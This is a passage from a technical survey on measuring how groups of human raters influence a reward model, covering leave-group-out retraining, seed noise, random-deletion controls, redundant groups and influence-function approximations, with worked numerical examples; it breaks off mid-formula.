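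The other dataset, Personal-LLM, has 100 simulated users whose preferences come from ten existing reward models. The minority is the 15% of users whose preferences the others share least. The standard model was right 57% of the time for them and 88% of the time for everyone else. It was almost bound to fit the minority worse, because they were chosen for disagreeing with the other users. A minority defined this way may or may not match a demographic group. If a demographic minority has the same preferences as the majority, the pooled model will serve both equally well.

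Zhao and colleagues also came close to repeating the one-model-per-group experiment with reward models. They trained a personalized reward model, which receives information about the user along with the prompt, on everyone's comparisons, then continued training it on the minority's comparisons alone.

| Training | Personal-LLM: minority | Personal-LLM: majority | DSP: minority | DSP: majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
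| Standard model, everyone's comparisons | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Personalized model, everyone's comparisons | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| The same, then the minority's alone | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |

The extra training raised accuracy for the minority by 13 to 16 points and lowered it for the majority by 15 points in one dataset and 29 in the other. So when groups want different things, their comparisons can produce very different reward models. The simulated groups probably differ more sharply than real ones do. In Ali and colleagues' experiment, the human raters often disagreed within their own groups, and the models differed by only a few points.

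### Producing a model alone and contributing to a pool

These experiments train a model on one group's ratings alone, so they show what that group would produce if nobody else had a say. They don't measure the group's influence on a pooled model, which also depends on everyone else's ratings. Even if the liberal model is more emotionally aware than the conservative one, liberals may not be making the pooled model more emotionally aware.

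In an invented example, a group casts 100 votes on a single pair of answers, 80 for A and 20 for B. A model fitted to these votes alone has a score gap of log(80/20), or 1.39. If other people add 900 votes, the group's contribution is the gap fitted to all 1,000 votes minus the gap fitted to the other 900.

| Everyone else's votes (A to B) | Group alone | Pooled gap | Gap without the group | Contribution |
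|---|---|---|---|---|
| 720 to 180 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 450 to 450 | 1.39 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 440 to 460 | 1.39 | 0.08 | −0.04 | 0.12 |
| 180 to 720 | 1.39 | −1.05 | −1.39 | 0.34 |

The model trained on the group's ratings alone is identical in all four rows, so studying that model can't distinguish these cases. In the first row, the group adds nothing because everyone else already votes the same way. In the third row, it reverses the ranking. In the last row, it moves the gap more than in any other, but B still wins easily.

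The same problem affects the minority in DSP. A reward model trained only on the minority's comparisons goes against the majority's preferences, but the standard model, trained on the pooled comparisons, follows them. The published accuracies don't show whether the minority's comparisons narrowed some of the pooled model's score gaps or had almost no effect on it.

An auditor also cannot infer how much a group of raters contributed from how well the pooled model fits its ratings. Li and colleagues reduced one reward model's average gap in agreement from 5.5 to 3.1 points without changing any rater's share of the original comparisons. They did this by training the model further to give more equal scores to GPT-4o's answers for different groups. This training also lowered the model's scores on a standard benchmark, from 84.9 to 73.9 on difficult chat questions.

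Equal-sized training sets make the comparison between groups fairer, but they remove the effect of group size, which is one of the things that determine how much a group contributes to a pooled model. Ali and colleagues had 748 White participants and 138 Black participants, so White raters would supply more than five times as many ratings as Black raters to a model trained on everyone. The difference of 0.046 between the two groups' models comes from equal-sized training sets and doesn't measure either group's contribution to the pooled model. To measure a group's contribution, an auditor needs to compare the pooled model with a second model trained on the same data without that group's ratings.

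## What happens when a group's ratings are removed and the model is retrained?

Deleting some data, refitting the model and seeing what changes is the oldest way to measure influence. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, trace it to the statisticians Cook and Weisberg, who called it case deletion in 1982. The classic version deletes one data point at a time. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, define the same quantity for a whole group: pick any measure of a trained model, retrain without the group, and subtract the old value from the new one. If the measure is the score gap on a pair of answers, the leave-group-out effect is

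Δ₋g − Δ.

A negative effect on the gap between A and B means that the group's ratings were helping A.

### The procedure

1. Choose the test pairs before training anything, and keep them out of every training set. They should cover the subjects the auditor cares about and include both close contests and clear ones.
2. Train the reward model on everyone's comparisons several times, changing only the random seed. The seed fixes the starting values of any new parameters and the order in which the model sees the comparisons.
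3. For each group, delete its comparisons and train again with the same settings and the same list of seeds. Each run has to start from the original language model, because a finished reward model has already learned from the group.
4. For each test pair and each seed, subtract the full-data gap from the gap without the group, then average over seeds.
5. Count the ranking flips, meaning the pairs on which the average gap changes sign, and record how often each answer leads in the individual runs.

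Reusing the seeds in step 3 is meant to cancel some of the randomness in training. In *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on tracing a language model's outputs to its training data, two runs with the same seed start from identical parameters and go through the data in the same shuffled order, except that the deleted examples are skipped. If a gap has variance σ² between seeds, and ρ is the correlation between matched runs, the difference between two matched runs has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). Matching therefore helps as long as ρ is above zero. Removing a large group changes most of the batches, so ρ may be too small for matching to help much.

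Here is what the procedure gives for the earlier example of three groups and 1,000 votes on one pair.

| Removed | Votes left (A to B) | Score gap | Leave-group-out effect | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 510 to 490 | 0.040 | – | A |
| Group 1 | 160 to 340 | −0.754 | −0.794 | B |
| Group 2 | 390 to 310 | 0.230 | 0.190 | A |
| Group 3 | 470 to 330 | 0.354 | 0.314 | A |

Only group 1 is pivotal. The other two groups pulled the result towards B, so A's lead grows when either is removed. Group 3 has two thirds as many votes as group 2 but a larger effect, because its members disagree more with everyone else.

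### Retraining noise

The gaps in that table come from a formula, so refitting the same votes always gives the same numbers. Retraining a neural network on the same data can give different numbers. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each training run as a random draw from the distribution of models that a dataset could produce. Removing data changes that distribution, and the auditor sees only a few draws from before and after.

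Suppose a real reward model's score gap (A minus B) is normally distributed across seeds, with a mean of 0.040 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Then 42% of the runs on the full dataset rank B above A, and two runs on identical data disagree about the ranking almost half the time. An auditor who trained one model with group 2's ratings and one without them, and saw the ranking flip, would learn almost nothing about group 2's influence.

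Averaging over seeds makes the estimated effect more precise. With R independent runs on the full data and R without the group, the standard error of the estimate is σ√(2/R), which is 0.126 for five runs of each kind. Group 1's effect of −0.794 is more than six times that size, so it would stand out clearly. Group 2's effect of 0.190 is only 1.5 times the standard error and could easily be due to chance. With twenty runs of each kind, the standard error falls to 0.063, and group 2's effect is three times the standard error.

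How noisy training is depends on the model and the task. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) trained models on many random subsets of a dataset, with several random seeds for each subset, and divided the variance due to the seed by the variance due to the choice of subset. The median ratio was 3.43 for a small image classifier, so the seed mattered more than the choice of data. It was 0.39 for the language model GPT-2, and 0.19 for BERT, an older language model, on a task of matching questions to sentences. The BERT case is probably the closest to reward modeling, which also starts from a language model and trains it to judge text. But these ratios describe swapping one random subset for another. Removing a group that supplies 1% of the comparisons could have a much smaller effect, and the noise would then be larger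 relative to that effect.

Vary and colleagues also show that two seeds per subset are enough to estimate the noise. Two runs give a poor estimate of the variance for any one subset, but the errors mostly cancel when the auditor averages over all the subsets. An audit of ten groups with two runs each, plus two on the full data, would supply eleven variance estimates to average. Small effects still need many runs, because estimating the noise doesn't reduce it. In an extreme case, Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed single examples from the training data of a small network. Their predicted effects had almost no correlation with the results of individual retraining runs, but the correlation approached 90% when they averaged over hundreds of seeds. They chose the seeds independently for the full and reduced datasets, so matched seeds are convenient but not required.

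Testing more pairs is a poor substitute for more runs because, as Vary and colleagues point out, all the test results from one run share the same random variation from training. If a run happens to favor long answers slightly more than usual, the gaps for thousands of pairs shift together.

Noise also inflates the average influence, because that average ignores the sign of each change. In the example with five runs of each kind, a group with no effect would still appear to move the typical gap by about 0.10. The auditor can correct for this by averaging the squared changes and subtracting the variance that noise alone would produce, which is 2σ²/R for independent runs. Vary and colleagues use the same kind of subtraction for a related purpose.

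The simplest way to judge a flip count is to compare it with the number of flips that occur when no ratings are removed. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), a study of errors in machine-learning evaluation, compares two sound training pipelines that differ only in their random seeds. With random forests, which combine many randomized decision trees, changing the seed reversed the apparent winner 10.4% of the time. An auditor can likewise train a second batch of reward models on the full data and count the flips between the two batches. If 8% of test pairs flip between batches and 9% flip when a group's ratings are removed, the removal has little to do with most of those flips.

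Logistic regression showed no variation between seeds in the same study. A reward model also won't vary between seeds if the auditor freezes the language model and trains only the final scoring layer, with some regularization, until it converges. However, this method would miss any effect the group has on the features that the language model learns.

Finally, a group can affect how reliable a ranking is without changing the average gap. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training example whose removal barely changed a model's average prediction but made the predictions vary much more between runs. Suppose a reward model scores A above B by 0.3 on average with or without a group's ratings, but the gap's standard deviation between seeds is 0.1 with them and 0.6 without them. B then comes first in about 0.14% of runs with the ratings and 31% of runs without them. Step 5 records how often each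 answer leads because the average gap would not show this difference.

### Removing the same amount of data at random

Removing group 1 halves the dataset, which would change a reward model no matter who had supplied the missing data. The scores might shrink, or the model might learn less about rare subjects. Training also gets shorter if the number of passes through the data stays fixed, a complication that *LoRIF* reports in its removal experiments.

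No single training setting makes the full and reduced datasets fully comparable. The auditor could keep the number of training steps constant by making more passes over the reduced dataset, but the model would then see each remaining comparison more often. Verhoeven and colleagues found that their reward models performed best on unseen comparisons after one pass and substantially worse after longer training. Sana and colleagues add that the size of parameter updates can differ between rater pools even when the number of steps is the same.

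A better control is to delete the same number of comparisons at random, retrain with the same settings, and repeat this for several random draws. Random deletion leaves the mix of raters about the same, so any difference between the two kinds of removal comes from whose data was removed rather than how much.

In the three-group example, deleting 500 random votes leaves the gap close to 0.040 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.063 between draws. B comes first in about a quarter of the draws, so the flip after removing group 1 is weak evidence on its own. The size of the shift is much stronger evidence, because −0.794 is more than twelve times the standard deviation in magnitude. For random deletions as large as groups 2 and 3, the standard deviations are 0.041 and 0.032, so those groups' effects are also far larger than chance would produce.

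For real data, a fairer control deletes whole raters at random until it has removed as many comparisons as the group made. One person's choices tend to resemble each other, so deleting all the comparisons from 50 people usually changes a model more than deleting the same number scattered over 1,500 people. A control that deletes scattered comparisons would make almost any group seem unusually influential.

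*LoRIF* removed a quarter of a language model's training text, either the quarter its method rated most helpful for predicting a test passage or the quarter it rated least helpful, and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text badly. Removing the most helpful quarter raised perplexity by 13.1 on average, and removing the least helpful quarter lowered it by 4.2. Both models lost the same amount of text and trained for the same number of steps, so the difference of about 17 points must come from which text they lost. The averages cover only ten test passages and three seeds, but the gap is large.

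### Redundant groups can hide each other

A group that wins every dispute need not be pivotal if another group votes the same way, as the earlier example of two dominant groups showed. Koh and colleagues describe the same problem for clusters of similar data points, where removing one point changes little even though removing the whole cluster changes a lot.

Suppose groups P and Q each make 300 comparisons between A and B and prefer A in 70% of them, while group R makes 400 and prefers A in 40%.

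| Removed | Votes left (A to B) | Score gap | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 580 to 420 | 0.323 | A |
| P | 370 to 330 | 0.114 | A |
| Q | 370 to 330 | 0.114 | A |
| R | 420 to 180 | 0.847 | A |
| P and Q | 160 to 240 | −0.405 | B |

Removing either P or Q alone lowers A's lead over B by 0.208, and A still wins. Removing both lowers it by 0.728, 3.5 times as much, and B wins. An audit that removes one group at a time would therefore find no pivotal group.

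The audit would also rank the groups oddly. R has by far the largest effect, 0.524, even though it lost. Removing its votes changed the model a lot because no other group had similar votes. P and Q got the result they wanted but look less influential because when either was removed, the other's similar votes remained.

The result also depends on how the auditor divides raters into groups. If the dataset had recorded P and Q as a single group, that group would be pivotal. Splitting an age band of 18 to 34 into two narrower bands could remove a pivotal group from the findings, even though the ratings stay the same. Someone who wants a reassuring audit could easily get one by choosing the groups to suit, so it makes sense to fix the groups and the test pairs in advance.

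Real groups also overlap. According to figures that Verhoeven and colleagues compiled, 29% of PRISM's participants live in North America, and about two thirds of those are white. Removing the North Americans would remove nearly a third of all white participants, and the auditor couldn't tell from that one removal whether location or ethnicity was responsible for a change in the retrained model.

One remedy is to remove groups in pairs or larger sets as well as one at a time. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of groups, and the Shapley value averages a group's effect over them.

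### The group's prompts leave with its ratings

In the voting examples, everyone judges the same two answers, but most real preference data aren't collected this way. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, and Verhoeven and colleagues report that raters in Community Alignment received a ready-made opening prompt only about 2% of the time. Deleting a group's comparisons therefore also deletes the subjects its members asked about.

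Suppose one religious group wrote all the prompts about fasting. Without those prompts, the reward model has to score answers about fasting using whatever it learned elsewhere, such as a tendency to score longer answers higher. The gaps on fasting questions might change a lot, but they might have changed just as much if other people had rated the deleted prompts. Removing prompts at random doesn't solve this, because it takes a few from every subject and leaves most of the fasting prompts in place.

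Removing a group's ratings can also remove many of the answers its members rated. In PRISM, the first turn of a conversation offers answers from several chatbots, and the participant's favorite then supplies all the answers in later turns. A group that prefers one chatbot will therefore compare many more of its answers. Verhoeven and colleagues found that the identity of the chatbot was the strongest predictor of how their reward models performed on PRISM comparisons, so losing one chatbot's answers could easily affect the retrained model, separately from losing the group's preferences.

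A group's effect can also be hard to separate from the effect of how its raters were recruited. The memorized education trait reported in Community Alignment, described earlier, involves raters who came almost entirely from a second wave of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with less schooling. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these raters and the others in English proficiency or topics. But education and recruitment wave overlap so closely that removing the group would remove both, and an auditor couldn't tell which one mattered.

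The cleanest way to remove a group's ratings without also removing its prompts is to have every group rate the same prompts. The prompts and answers then stay in the training data with the other groups' ratings. Among the public datasets, Community Alignment's shared prompts come closest to this, though an audit limited to them would use only a small part of the data.

The alternative to deletion is to keep the group's prompts and answer pairs but replace its labels with those of other raters who judged the same pairs. The model then trains on the same texts for the same number of steps, and only the judgements differ. In the three-group example, 32% of the voters outside group 1 prefer A. Replacing group 1's 500 votes with votes that split the same way gives totals of 320 for A and 680 for B, and the gap is −0.754, the same as if group 1's votes had been deleted. For a single pair, replacement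 and deletion are equivalent because only the vote share matters. In a real reward model they can differ, and the difference is an estimate of how much of the leave-group-out effect came from losing prompts, answers and training data rather than opinions.

Replacement requires new labels wherever only one person rated a prompt, which is the case throughout PRISM. A reward model trained on the other raters could supply these labels inexpensively, but this would be nearly circular, since the new model would mostly learn what the first one already predicted. A compromise that needs no new labels is to match the control by subject. For each comparison the group made about religion, for example, the auditor deletes a comparison about religion made by a rater outside the group. This makes the control removal more like the group's removal, but it fails if the group supplied most of the comparisons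 on a subject.

### Existing experiments

Four searches of the preprint server arXiv found no study that removes a demographic or ideological group of raters from a reward model's training data and retrains the model. Such a study may exist elsewhere. The closest published experiments each lack some part of this design.

Verhoeven and colleagues retrained reward models after removing about a fifth of the raters at random each time. This is nearly the random control described above, but they didn't remove specific groups for comparison. Each random fifth contains roughly a fifth of every large group, so the mix of raters barely changes from one run to the next. Sana and colleagues changed the mix by training models on different pools of PRISM raters. But their pools differ in size and in several attributes at once, so the results don't isolate any single group's contribution.

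Koh and colleagues came closer in an older kind of language task, where a model decides whether two sentences agree, contradict each other or do neither. Crowdworkers had written the second sentence of each pair, and the researchers treated each worker as a group. The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict the worker's influence on the model's performance. Workers who improved it on some genres of text made it worse on others, so one overall figure would have hidden part of their effect. The researchers estimated most of these effects, but they checked the estimate for the most prolific worker by retraining a simple model without that worker's 35,000 examples.

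*Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023) follows the leave-group-out design most directly, with software that locates objects in images. The researchers divided their annotators into four groups of one to three people and left out each group in turn. The software scored highest, at 44.1, without the group that had supplied 38% of the annotations, and between 42.4 and 43.1 without each of the others. The researchers attribute the higher score to imprecise annotators. Losing so much data would normally lower the score, so the group's size is an unlikely explanation. But the results table gives only one score per removal, so a difference of one or two points could be retraining noise. Removing a group also changed the images used for training.

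The best precedent for removing whole subpopulations comes from image classification. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to classify portraits as young or old. Young women and old men were overrepresented in the training data, and the model was only 56.7% accurate on the worse of the other two groups. To find the subpopulations that did the most harm, the researchers used a datamodel, which predicts a trained model's output by adding up a contribution from each training example. Removing five of these subpopulations entirely, including young people with gray hair and old people with bushy eyebrows, and retraining raised accuracy on the worst group to 68.4%.

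A gain of nearly 12 points shows that removing coherent groups can substantially change how a model treats other people. An auditor should probably expect a smaller gain from a typical group, because Jain and colleagues picked the five subpopulations that looked most harmful, and many of the pictures in them seemed mislabelled. The groups are also made up of the people in the pictures, not the people who labelled the pictures. The researchers' main experiment, which removed individual pictures, did include a random-removal baseline, and deleting the pictures chosen by the datamodel improved the worst group's accuracy more efficiently than deleting random ones.

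The materials for a first audit of raters are already public. *PEBS* trained its pooled reward model on comparisons from 1,113 PRISM participants and tested it on 278 others. A version with about a fourteenth as many parameters was only about three percentage points less accurate, so an auditor could use it to run more seeds and more random controls with the same compute. But the audit would still need new labels, or Community Alignment's shared prompts, to separate the raters' opinions from the subjects they chose.

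## Can a group's effect be estimated without retraining?

Retraining a reward model for every group and every seed takes a lot of compute, and the auditor has to do it again for each new way of dividing the raters. Influence functions estimate a group's effect without retraining. The auditor takes one finished model, calculates how its parameters would start to change if the group's comparisons counted slightly less, and assumes that they would keep changing at the same rate until the comparisons were removed entirely. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to study how sensitive an estimate is to single data points, and Koh and Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017.

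### Deriving the influence score

Let ℓ_i(θ) be the loss on comparison i, and let L(θ) now be the sum of these losses instead of their average, which doesn't move the minimum. Give every comparison from group g the weight 1 − t. At t = 0 the group counts fully, and at t = 1 it is gone. Write θ(t) for the parameters that minimise the reweighted loss, and θ̂ for the finished model's parameters, θ(0). At a minimum the slopes are zero, so

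∇L(θ(t)) − t Σ ∇ℓ_i(θ(t)) = 0,

where the sum runs over the group's comparisons and ∇, the gradient, lists the slope with respect to each parameter. Differentiating with respect to t and setting t to 0 gives

H θ′(0) = Σ ∇ℓ_i(θ̂), or θ′(0) = H⁻¹ Σ ∇ℓ_i(θ̂).

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L at θ̂. If f(θ) is the measure the auditor cares about, such as the score gap on one test pair, the chain rule gives the group's influence score:

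I(g) = ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ Σ ∇ℓ_i(θ̂).

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last factor is the group's combined pull on the parameters. In the finished model all the raters' pulls cancel, so removing one group leaves the others' pull unopposed. Comparisons whose outcomes the model gives a low probability pull hardest, as described earlier. The inverse Hessian converts the pull into a movement of the parameters. Where many comparisons hold the parameters in place, the loss curves steeply and the parameters move only a little before the pulls balance again. The first factor is how much the measure changes as the parameters move. A group can move the parameters a long way without affecting a particular test pair.

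The score has the same sign as the leave-group-out effect, so a negative score on the gap between A and B again means the group was helping A. Many papers use the opposite sign because they estimate the effect of giving a data point more weight.

The first two factors are the same for every group, so a group's score is the sum of its comparisons' scores. Once the auditor has scored each comparison, they can score any grouping by addition alone, whether by age, by country or by both. If the groups are fixed in advance, the auditor can also add up each group's gradients first and calculate one score per group. *TiKMiX* (2025) uses gradient accumulation in this way to score whole domains of text in language-model training.

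### The three groups again

In the example of three groups and 1,000 votes, the only parameter is the score gap, and the model gives A a 51% chance of winning. Each vote for A has a slope of −0.49 and each vote for B a slope of 0.51. Group 1 cast 350 votes for A and 150 for B, so its summed gradient is 350 × (−0.49) + 150 × 0.51 = −95. The Hessian is 1,000 × 0.51 × 0.49 = 249.9, and the measure is the parameter itself, so the first factor is 1. The influence score is −95/249.9, or −0.380.

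| Removed | Summed gradient | Influence score | Newton step | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | −95 | −0.380 | −0.760 | −0.794 |
| Group 2 | 33 | 0.132 | 0.189 | 0.190 |
| Group 3 | 62 | 0.248 | 0.310 | 0.314 |

The scores have the right signs and rank the groups correctly, but they are all too small. Group 1's real effect is more than twice its score, because the Hessian is computed from all 1,000 votes, although only 500 remain once group 1 is removed. With half the votes, the same gradient moves the gap about twice as far.

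A Newton step corrects for this by recomputing the Hessian on the remaining data:

I_N(g) = ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H₋g⁻¹ Σ ∇ℓ_i(θ̂).

For group 1, H₋g is 500 × 0.51 × 0.49, or about 125, and the estimate becomes −0.760. The remaining error comes from the curvature changing as the gap moves. With a single pair of answers, the Newton step is the influence score divided by 1 − s, where s is the group's share of the votes. Group 3 has a fifth of the votes, so its Newton step is only a quarter larger than its influence score.

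The three influence scores add up to zero because the gradients of all the comparisons cancel at the minimum. (Regularization or early stopping makes the cancellation inexact.) So a score can't be read as a group's share of the total influence. If there are only two groups, their scores are equal and opposite even if one supplied 990 comparisons and the other ten.

Underestimation matters most when the auditor is looking for ranking flips. In the earlier example, groups P and Q both favor A, group R favors B, and A leads by 0.323. P and Q each have an influence score of −0.148, so the predicted change from removing both is −0.296, which leaves A ahead by 0.027. Removing them actually changes the gap by −0.728, so B wins by 0.405. The Newton step predicts a change of −0.739 and gets the flip right. Adding up influence scores ignores that either group's ratings can make up for the loss of the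 other's, and an auditor would want to discover this kind of overlap.

### Making it work for a large model

Min and colleagues audited a reward model with 8 billion parameters. They trained only about 42 million of them, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small trainable matrices to a frozen language model. Even for those parameters, the Hessian would have nearly two quadrillion entries, making it too large to store or invert.

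They relied on DataInf, an approximation that Kwon and colleagues published in 2024. Let v be the gradient of one comparison's loss. DataInf replaces the curvature that the comparison contributes with v vᵀ, and adds a small constant λ along the diagonal so that an inverse exists. For a single comparison the inverse has a simple formula:

(v vᵀ + λI)⁻¹ = (1/λ) (I − v vᵀ / (λ + vᵀv)).

The proper next step would be to average the curvature over all the comparisons and then invert the result. DataInf instead inverts the curvature for each comparison and then averages the inverses, which gives a different answer. For example, if two comparisons have curvatures of 1 and 3, the inverse of the average is 0.5, but the average of the inverses is 0.67. The shortcut reduces the whole calculation to dot products between gradients.

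Min and colleagues then compressed the gradients, since compression preserves dot products quite well. They shuffled each gradient's 42 million entries into a fixed random order, multiplied each entry by a random +1 or −1, divided the entries into 65,536 bins and summed each bin. The compressed version ran about 2.5 times as fast as DataInf alone and found planted biases about as well.

### Finding planted biases in a reward model

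Min and colleagues tested whether influence scores can find biased ratings by planting biased ratings in a dataset. They drew 15,000 comparisons from the part of HH in which raters judged helpfulness, and trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta. In the first experiment, they made the longer answer the winner in a fifth of the comparisons, which flipped 6.56% of all the labels. In the second, they flipped 4.17% of the labels to favor sycophantic answers, which flatter the user or agree too readily. Two commercial language models had rated how sycophantic each answer was.

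The measure f was the loss on validation comparisons that the researchers chose to expose the bias. The length set had 2,629 comparisons in which the preferred answer was shorter, and the sycophancy set had 171 in which the preferred answer was less sycophantic. A training comparison looks suspicious if giving it more weight would raise f.

The researchers ranked the training comparisons by how suspicious they looked. They measured the ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen flipped comparison ranks above a randomly chosen unflipped one (0.5 for a random ranking).

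| Method | Length bias | Sycophancy bias |
|---|---|---|
| Influence scores | 0.80 | 0.711 |
| Other scoring methods | About 0.6 | About 0.6 |

The other methods used either the reward model's uncertainty about a comparison or the distance between its internal activations and those of the validation set. Min and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro to pick the more helpful answer in each pair. At the same rate of false alarms, influence scores found a larger share of the flipped labels than either model, beating GPT-4o by 5.3% on length and 14.8% on sycophancy, and Gemini by 25.6% and 11.9%.

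Another test used the original HH labels, with nothing planted. People reviewed the 100 comparisons that looked most suspicious by the length criterion and 100 random ones.

| Reviewers' judgement | Most suspicious 100 | Random 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | 47 | 13 |
| Correct | 38 | 69 |
| Tie | 15 | 18 |

The method clearly finds comparisons that the reviewers disagree with, but "mislabelled" here means that the reviewers preferred the other answer. Some raters may like long answers, and if those raters are more common in one group, a cleanup based on these scores would delete that group's honest preferences as errors. Nobody can check whether this would happen in HH because its public files don't separate the raters.

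A final experiment comes closer to testing a difference in values. HelpSteer2, another public dataset, has human ratings of each answer's correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Min and colleagues invented two raters who weight these ratings differently. Alice, the expert, labels only 432 pairs of answers. Bob labels 8,218 pairs, and his choices initially match what Alice would have chosen about 73% of the time. The researchers trained a reward model on Bob's labels and calculated how much each label influenced the loss on Alice's pairs. They then trained a standard classifier to separate Bob's helpful labels from his harmful ones, and derived new weights for Bob from the result. His label accuracy rose by 15.8%, and the reward model's accuracy on Alice's pairs rose by 2.2%. Two methods based on distances between activations made Bob's labelling worse. The influence scores worked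 with as few as 50 of Alice's labels.

None of these experiments involves a real group of raters. The biases in the first two came from deliberately flipped labels, and Alice and Bob are simulated raters defined by formulas. Bob also labelled the entire training set, so his case doesn't show how to separate one group's contribution from a pool. The results do suggest that influence scores can identify comparisons that push a reward model towards a known preference. If a dataset identified its raters, an auditor could add up these scores by group.

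The scores depend strongly on the choice of validation set. When Min and colleagues replaced their HH validation set with comparisons from HelpSteer2, the AUC fell to 0.620. In an audit of rater groups, a validation set made from one group's preferences will tend to make comparisons from groups that disagree with it count as harmful. Using the score gap on a test pair as the measure avoids this problem, because it doesn't require assuming that either answer is right.

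Min and colleagues judged their scores by how useful they were for finding biases. They did not compare the scores with exact influence values, which would be infeasible to compute for a model this large. When they flipped the labels of some suspicious comparisons and retrained, accuracy on the validation sets improved, but that doesn't show whether the scores predict the size of a change.

### Pruning and retraining a reward model

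Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, retrained a small reward model after removing comparisons from its training data. The model was based on Llama-3.2-1B and learned from about 8,500 comparisons of short summaries. They scored each comparison by its average influence on 100 validation comparisons, using an iterative method instead of DataInf for the inverse Hessian. Removing the tenth of the data that looked most harmful raised test accuracy by 1.5%. This gain was about one standard error with 1,000 test comparisons, and it was not statistically significant.

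Removing the most helpful comparisons had a larger effect. The researchers compared influence scores with gradient similarity, which leaves out the Hessian and measures only whether a training comparison and a validation comparison pull the parameters the same way. Deleting the 30% of comparisons ranked most helpful by gradient similarity reduced the model to random guessing, while deleting the top 30% by influence score left it at roughly 56% accuracy. Gradient similarity was therefore better at identifying the valuable comparisons, and including an approximate Hessian made the ranking worse. The two methods gave largely the same list of the most harmful comparisons, but their lists of the most helpful ones overlapped barely more than expected by chance.

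This was one small dataset, and the researchers had discarded the posts being summarized. Still, an auditor should be uneasy if the list of most influential comparisons depends this much on how the software approximates a matrix. A sensible precaution would be to calculate group scores both ways and check whether the groups rank in the same order.

### How accurate are the scores for whole groups?

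The derivation assumes a small change in weights, but removing a whole group is a large one. Koh and colleagues tested how much this matters for logistic regression, which has the same kind of loss as a reward model but keeps its features fixed. For each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training data. They tried to make the approximation fail by choosing groups of similar points, such as those sharing a feature value or cluster. Then they removed each group, refitted the model, and compared the real effect with the influence score.

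The rank correlations between scores and effects ranged from 0.89 to 0.99, so the groups with the largest scores nearly always had the largest effects. The scores themselves, however, were often far too small. The crowdworkers who wrote sentences for a language task, described earlier, are probably the closest thing to rater groups in the study. For them, the correlations ranged from 0.77 to 0.86.

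Koh and colleagues also showed that such good results are not guaranteed. They constructed artificial data on which the influence score and the Newton step had opposite signs for some groups. They also constructed data in which each group consisted of copies of a single data point. There the signs were right, but the scores underestimated some groups' effects so much more than others' that they no longer ranked the groups correctly.

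The second construction is more worrying for an audit of raters, because it shows that influence scores are least reliable for groups that supplied most of the evidence on a subject. When a group consists of copies of one point, the Newton step equals the influence score divided by 1 minus the group's share of the curvature in that direction. With a single pair of answers, this share is the group's share of the votes. In a model that covers many subjects, it is closer to the group's share of the evidence on the relevant subject. For example, one group might supply 90% of the comparisons about religious practice, and another 10% of those about cooking. If they have equal influence scores on test pairs from their own subjects, and the two subjects share no parameters, the first group's effect is about 10 times its score and the second's is about 1.1 times.

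Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, worked out how the two errors grow in a simple case, logistic regression with random, normally distributed features. Let k be the number of comparisons removed at random, and d the number of features. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the gap between the influence estimate and the Newton step is larger than the Newton step's own error by a factor of

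√(k/d) + √(d/k).

If one number is 100 times the other, the factor is about 10. The proof requires both numbers to be much smaller than the square root of the dataset's size. This isn't true of a large reward model, but Rubinstein and Hopkins don't expect an abrupt change when the condition fails.

Engineers rarely use Newton steps on large models because each removed group requires a new inverse Hessian, while influence scores reuse the same one. This matters less for an audit of ten fixed groups than for a search through millions of possible subsets. If the auditor trains only a final scoring layer on frozen features, ten inversions are manageable. Both approximations are most trustworthy for models like this, but they are hardly needed there because refitting the layer without each group also takes little compute and gives the exact answer.

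### Attempts to correct the sum

Several researchers have tried to correct the underestimation while keeping most of the speed. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) takes a Newton step for each data point and adds up the results. For logistic regression, this divides each point's influence score by 1 − h, where h is the point's leverage, roughly the share of the curvature in the point's direction that comes from the point itself. In tests that removed between 0.1% and 5% of the data from five datasets of images, sounds and emails, the rescaled scores followed the real effects closely, while the ordinary scores usually underestimated them.

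The rescaling helps when there are about as many parameters as data points, or more, because a single point can then have a lot of leverage. It wouldn't help much with the three groups. Each of the 1,000 votes has a leverage of 0.001, so group 1's score changes only from −0.380 to −0.381. Removing any one vote has little effect, but group 1's votes together make up half the data. The theory behind the method assumes that different points mostly pull the model in unrelated directions, which is least true of raters who share a preference and judge similar prompts.

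Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, kept the total weight constant by increasing everyone else's weight as the group's weight fell. This change alone divides a group's score by 1 − p, where p is the group's share of the data, and it reproduces the Newton step exactly in the three-group example. They then added a second-order term that depends on how the group's curvature differs from the average. In logistic regression on handwritten digits, the full correction improved the correlation with retraining by at least 15% for groups of similar images, and by more than 40% in almost all cases when they removed over 36% of the data at random. In a neural network with two hidden layers, neither the original nor the corrected scores correlated significantly with the real effects.

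A newer correction works on a different part of the problem. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, left the estimated movement of the parameters alone and looked at how the measure responds to it. Their estimate adds a term for each pair of data points in the group:

Estimated effect = I(g) + ½ uᵀ H_f u,

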